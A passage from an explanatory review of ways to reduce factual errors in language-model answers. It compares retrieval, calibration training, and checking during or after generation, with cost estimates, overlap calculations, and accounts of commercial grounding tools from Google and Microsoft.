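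These results are weaker evidence than they look. The methods differ in more than timing, and on FEVER the post-hoc methods were given the claim while the others had to write it. The FEVER scores are also hard to reconcile. Saxena and colleagues define the share of expected sources cited almost exactly as they define recall, and a recall of 27% would limit correctness to 43%, below the reported 94%. The 27% and 94% figures presumably cover different sets of answers. Attaching a source to a claim is also a different task from correcting the claim.

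Comparing results across papers is even less reliable. Kang and colleagues, testing EVER, measured a FActScore of 36.8% for Llama 2 7B's unedited biographies, while Li and Flanigan, testing RAC, measured 48.7% for the same model's. That 12-point difference is larger than the gain from many of the methods, so comparing the two papers' results gives only weak evidence of which method is better.

### Supplying documents compared with training

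Giving a model documents when it answers can have a far larger effect than the timing of a check. *Only Say What You Know* tested three models with and without retrieved documents on two sets of questions. The table gives VeriScores out of 100. "Calibration training" is the first stage of calibration-aware generation, the paper's method.

| Model and test set | Original | With documents | Binary RAR | Calibration training | Calibration training and documents |
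|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 39.90 | 84.40 | 40.05 | 49.73 | 86.45 |
| Qwen3-14B, biographies | 43.47 | 87.62 | 46.50 | 54.70 | 89.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 48.18 | 81.31 | 55.66 | 61.10 | 88.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, FAVA | 71.21 | 73.16 | 72.04 | 73.42 | 76.39 |
| Qwen3-14B, FAVA | 70.67 | 81.84 | 74.11 | 76.63 | 84.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FAVA | 64.59 | 69.01 | 74.15 | 77.03 | 81.23 |

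Giving Qwen3-8B documents raised its biography score by 44.5 points, while calibration training raised it by 9.8 and this re-run of Binary RAR barely raised it. On FAVA, documents added only about two points for the same model. For Llama, both kinds of training helped more than documents did.

The biography questions concern 183 people with Wikipedia pages, so a search for the name can find one page with most of the answer. The 151 FAVA questions need facts from several sources, and a search is less likely to find them all. Qwen3-8B also had a lot to gain on the biographies, where the evidence supported only 31% of its unaided claims. On FAVA, it already had a precision of 64% and a recall of 86%, so its main problem was probably deciding which claims to leave out. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately for answers written with documents, so this explanation is untested.

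Much of the evidence for checks that rely on search, such as EVER and RAC, comes from biographies. These checks may help much less on questions with no obvious page to look up.

### What each approach requires

| | Training with a contradiction penalty | Checking during writing | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cost arises | Once, before release, and again for each new model | With every answer | With every answer that someone chooses to check |
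| Searches and checker calls per answer | None | Usually at least one of each per detail, and more after a rewrite | From one search for the whole answer to one or more per claim |
| Delay to the reader | None | Each sentence waits for its check | None if the reader sees the draft first, otherwise the whole check |
| Use without an internet connection | The model keeps what it learned | Needs a stored collection of documents | Needs a stored collection, or can wait for a connection |
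| Record of verdicts | None for the user's answer | Available if the system saves its verdicts and discarded sentences | Available, alongside the original answer |
| Errors it is best placed to catch | Kinds of claim the model often gets wrong | Errors that later sentences would build on | Conflicts between distant parts of the answer |
| Effect of a checker mistake | If repeated, it can change many future answers | It changes a sentence, and perhaps what follows | It changes one answer, and a reviewer can undo it |

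### The cost of checking 20 claims

Suppose an answer has 20 claims in ten sentences, and three of the sentences contain one false claim each. A search takes half a second and costs $0.001, while a model call takes one second and costs $0.0002. Independent steps run at the same time, and every correction works on the first attempt. These prices and times are invented and exclude writing the answer itself.

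A sentence-by-sentence check modelled on EVER lists the details in a sentence, turns them into questions, searches for each one and gives two verdicts. That takes four model calls, two searches and 3.5 seconds. Each rewrite adds one call and a second check of the sentence.

A post-hoc check extracts claims from all ten sentences at once, then runs 20 searches and gives 20 verdicts. It revises the answer to correct the three false claims.

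| Approach | Searches | Model calls | Added time (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During writing | 26 | 55 | 48.5 | $0.037 per answer |
| Afterwards | 20 | 34 | 4.5 | $0.027 per answer |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | About $5,300 once |

The training figure is based on 256,000 answers, as in a typical Binary RAR run. Each check costs $0.001 because the checker reads several long passages, so the checks cost $256 in total. Searching once for each of 32,000 questions adds $32, and the other $5,000 is for computing power. Training therefore costs as much as checking about 200,000 finished answers. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a hospital that asks a few hundred questions a week would take more than a decade.

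The 48.5 seconds may bother a reader less than the total suggests. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes about five seconds to read a 20-word sentence, so the next sentence is usually ready in time unless it needs a rewrite. Software that needs the complete answer has to wait the full 48.5 seconds.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured real checks on answers averaging 465 words. VeriScore used 33.6 searches and 45.3 model calls per answer. Scaled to 20 claims, that is 20 searches and 27 calls, close to the example's figures before corrections. SAFE used 94 searches and 125 calls per answer.

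The extra work didn't make SAFE more accurate. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, its balanced accuracy averaged 53.5%, compared with 64.5% for VeriScore. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a second search aimed at uncertain claims raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, while doubling the number of results read from the first search lowered it to 11%.

### Checks in commercial products

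Cloud providers sell checks for finished text. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares a text with up to 200 facts supplied by the developer. It returns citations and a support score, which is higher when the facts support a larger share of the claims. A chatbot can filter out answers that score below a threshold. This score is a stricter test than a contradiction penalty, because a claim the facts don't mention can lower it. However, the service skips claims it decides don't need checking, according to Google Cloud's *grounded generation service.proto*, a file that defines the service's data format.

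Google says the check takes less than half a second, short enough to run on every reply. But the developer supplies the facts beforehand, and a system that had to search for them would take longer. The service also treats each sentence as a single claim, even if the sentence gives the right birthplace for the chemist but the wrong year for her medal.

Microsoft offers a similar check that can also correct the text. In its example, an answer names the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, but the source gives v2.2, so the service changes the answer to match. The checker is a language model trained for natural language inference. Microsoft says that developers who had asked a general model whether a text was grounded missed too many unsupported claims.

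Microsoft's correction tool makes the answer agree with the source, even if the source is out of date. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft acknowledges the tool doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Search assistants usually show links beside their claims, but a link doesn't prove that the claim was checked against the page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. Their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider, and it fell as the agents searched more. The paper recommends building citation checks into the agents.

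Such checks may work less well in use than in tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a tool, CiteAudit, that was 97% accurate on generated test cases but 90% accurate on real ones. It also cites SemanticCite, which was 84% accurate at judging whether a source supported a claim but needs access to the source, which may be behind a paywall.

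### When combining checks helps

A developer could penalise contradictions during training, give the model documents and check the finished answer. Each step reduces errors further only if it prevents or catches some that the others miss.

Suppose a search finds the right passage for 75% of false claims, and the checker catches 80% of the false claims for which it has that passage. The check then catches 60% of all false claims. How much a second check adds depends on what it shares with the first:

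| Second check | False claims caught by at least one check |
|---|---|
| Same search results, same verdicts | 60% |
| Same search results, independent checker | 0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 72% |
| Independent search and checker | 1 − 0.4² = 84% |

Even many checkers using the same search results can't catch more than 75% of false claims. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, two independent checks together flag almost 10%.

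EVER's results show this kind of overlap. Without help, 63.2% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were unsupported. Supplying passages before writing reduced this to 20.6%, and checking each sentence against search results reduced it to 23.1%. If the two steps had removed errors independently, using both would have left

63.2% × (20.6 / 63.2) × (23.1 / 63.2) ≈ 7.5%

The actual figure was 13.6%. The same calculation gives 1.4% for GPT-3.5, but the actual figure was 4.2%. Both steps relied on retrieved text, so they probably missed many of the same facts. Some of the remaining errors may also be scoring mistakes that neither step could remove.

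The gains from calibration training and retrieved documents overlap less on some question sets than on others. On biographies, the two together raised Qwen3-8B's VeriScore by 46.6 points, while their separate gains add up to 54.3. On FAVA, the combined gain was 5.2 points, slightly more than the sum of 4.2, and for Llama it was almost equal to the sum. The FAVA results make sense if documents supply missing facts while training helps the model leave out doubtful claims. But Qwen3-14B gained less than the sum on both sets, so the pattern isn't consistent.

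Checking finished answers with the same checker used in training may add little. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the checker can catch 60 of them. If training removes 45 of those 60 and none of the others, 55 false claims remain, and the checker can catch only 15 of them, or 27%. A developer who used Qwen3-32B as the checker in training would therefore probably gain more by checking answers with a different model. The search should differ too, since *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* warns that using a single retrieval channel exposes corrections to that channel's biases and gaps.

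A second check can also improve citations. Removing the natural language inference check from *VeriCite* (2025) left the answers about as correct as before but made the citations less reliable.

An ordinary program can independently check a model's calculations. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, had a program test equations while a model was still writing. The program puts sample numbers into both sides of an equation. If the results differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the mistake and adds a note about the mismatch, and the model continues from there. Each test took about 25 milliseconds of processor time, and answers grew by only 6% to 7%.

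Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the largest of three models, and by 1.4 and 3.0 points for the other two. Nearly all of the improvement came from answers in which the program had found an error. Elimelech and colleagues didn't compare this with running the same tests at the end, so the gain doesn't show whether checking during generation works better than checking afterwards. A similar program could catch a wrong total in a financial report even if the search had missed the relevant page. But it would accept a correct sum of two false figures, and catching those requires retrieved evidence.
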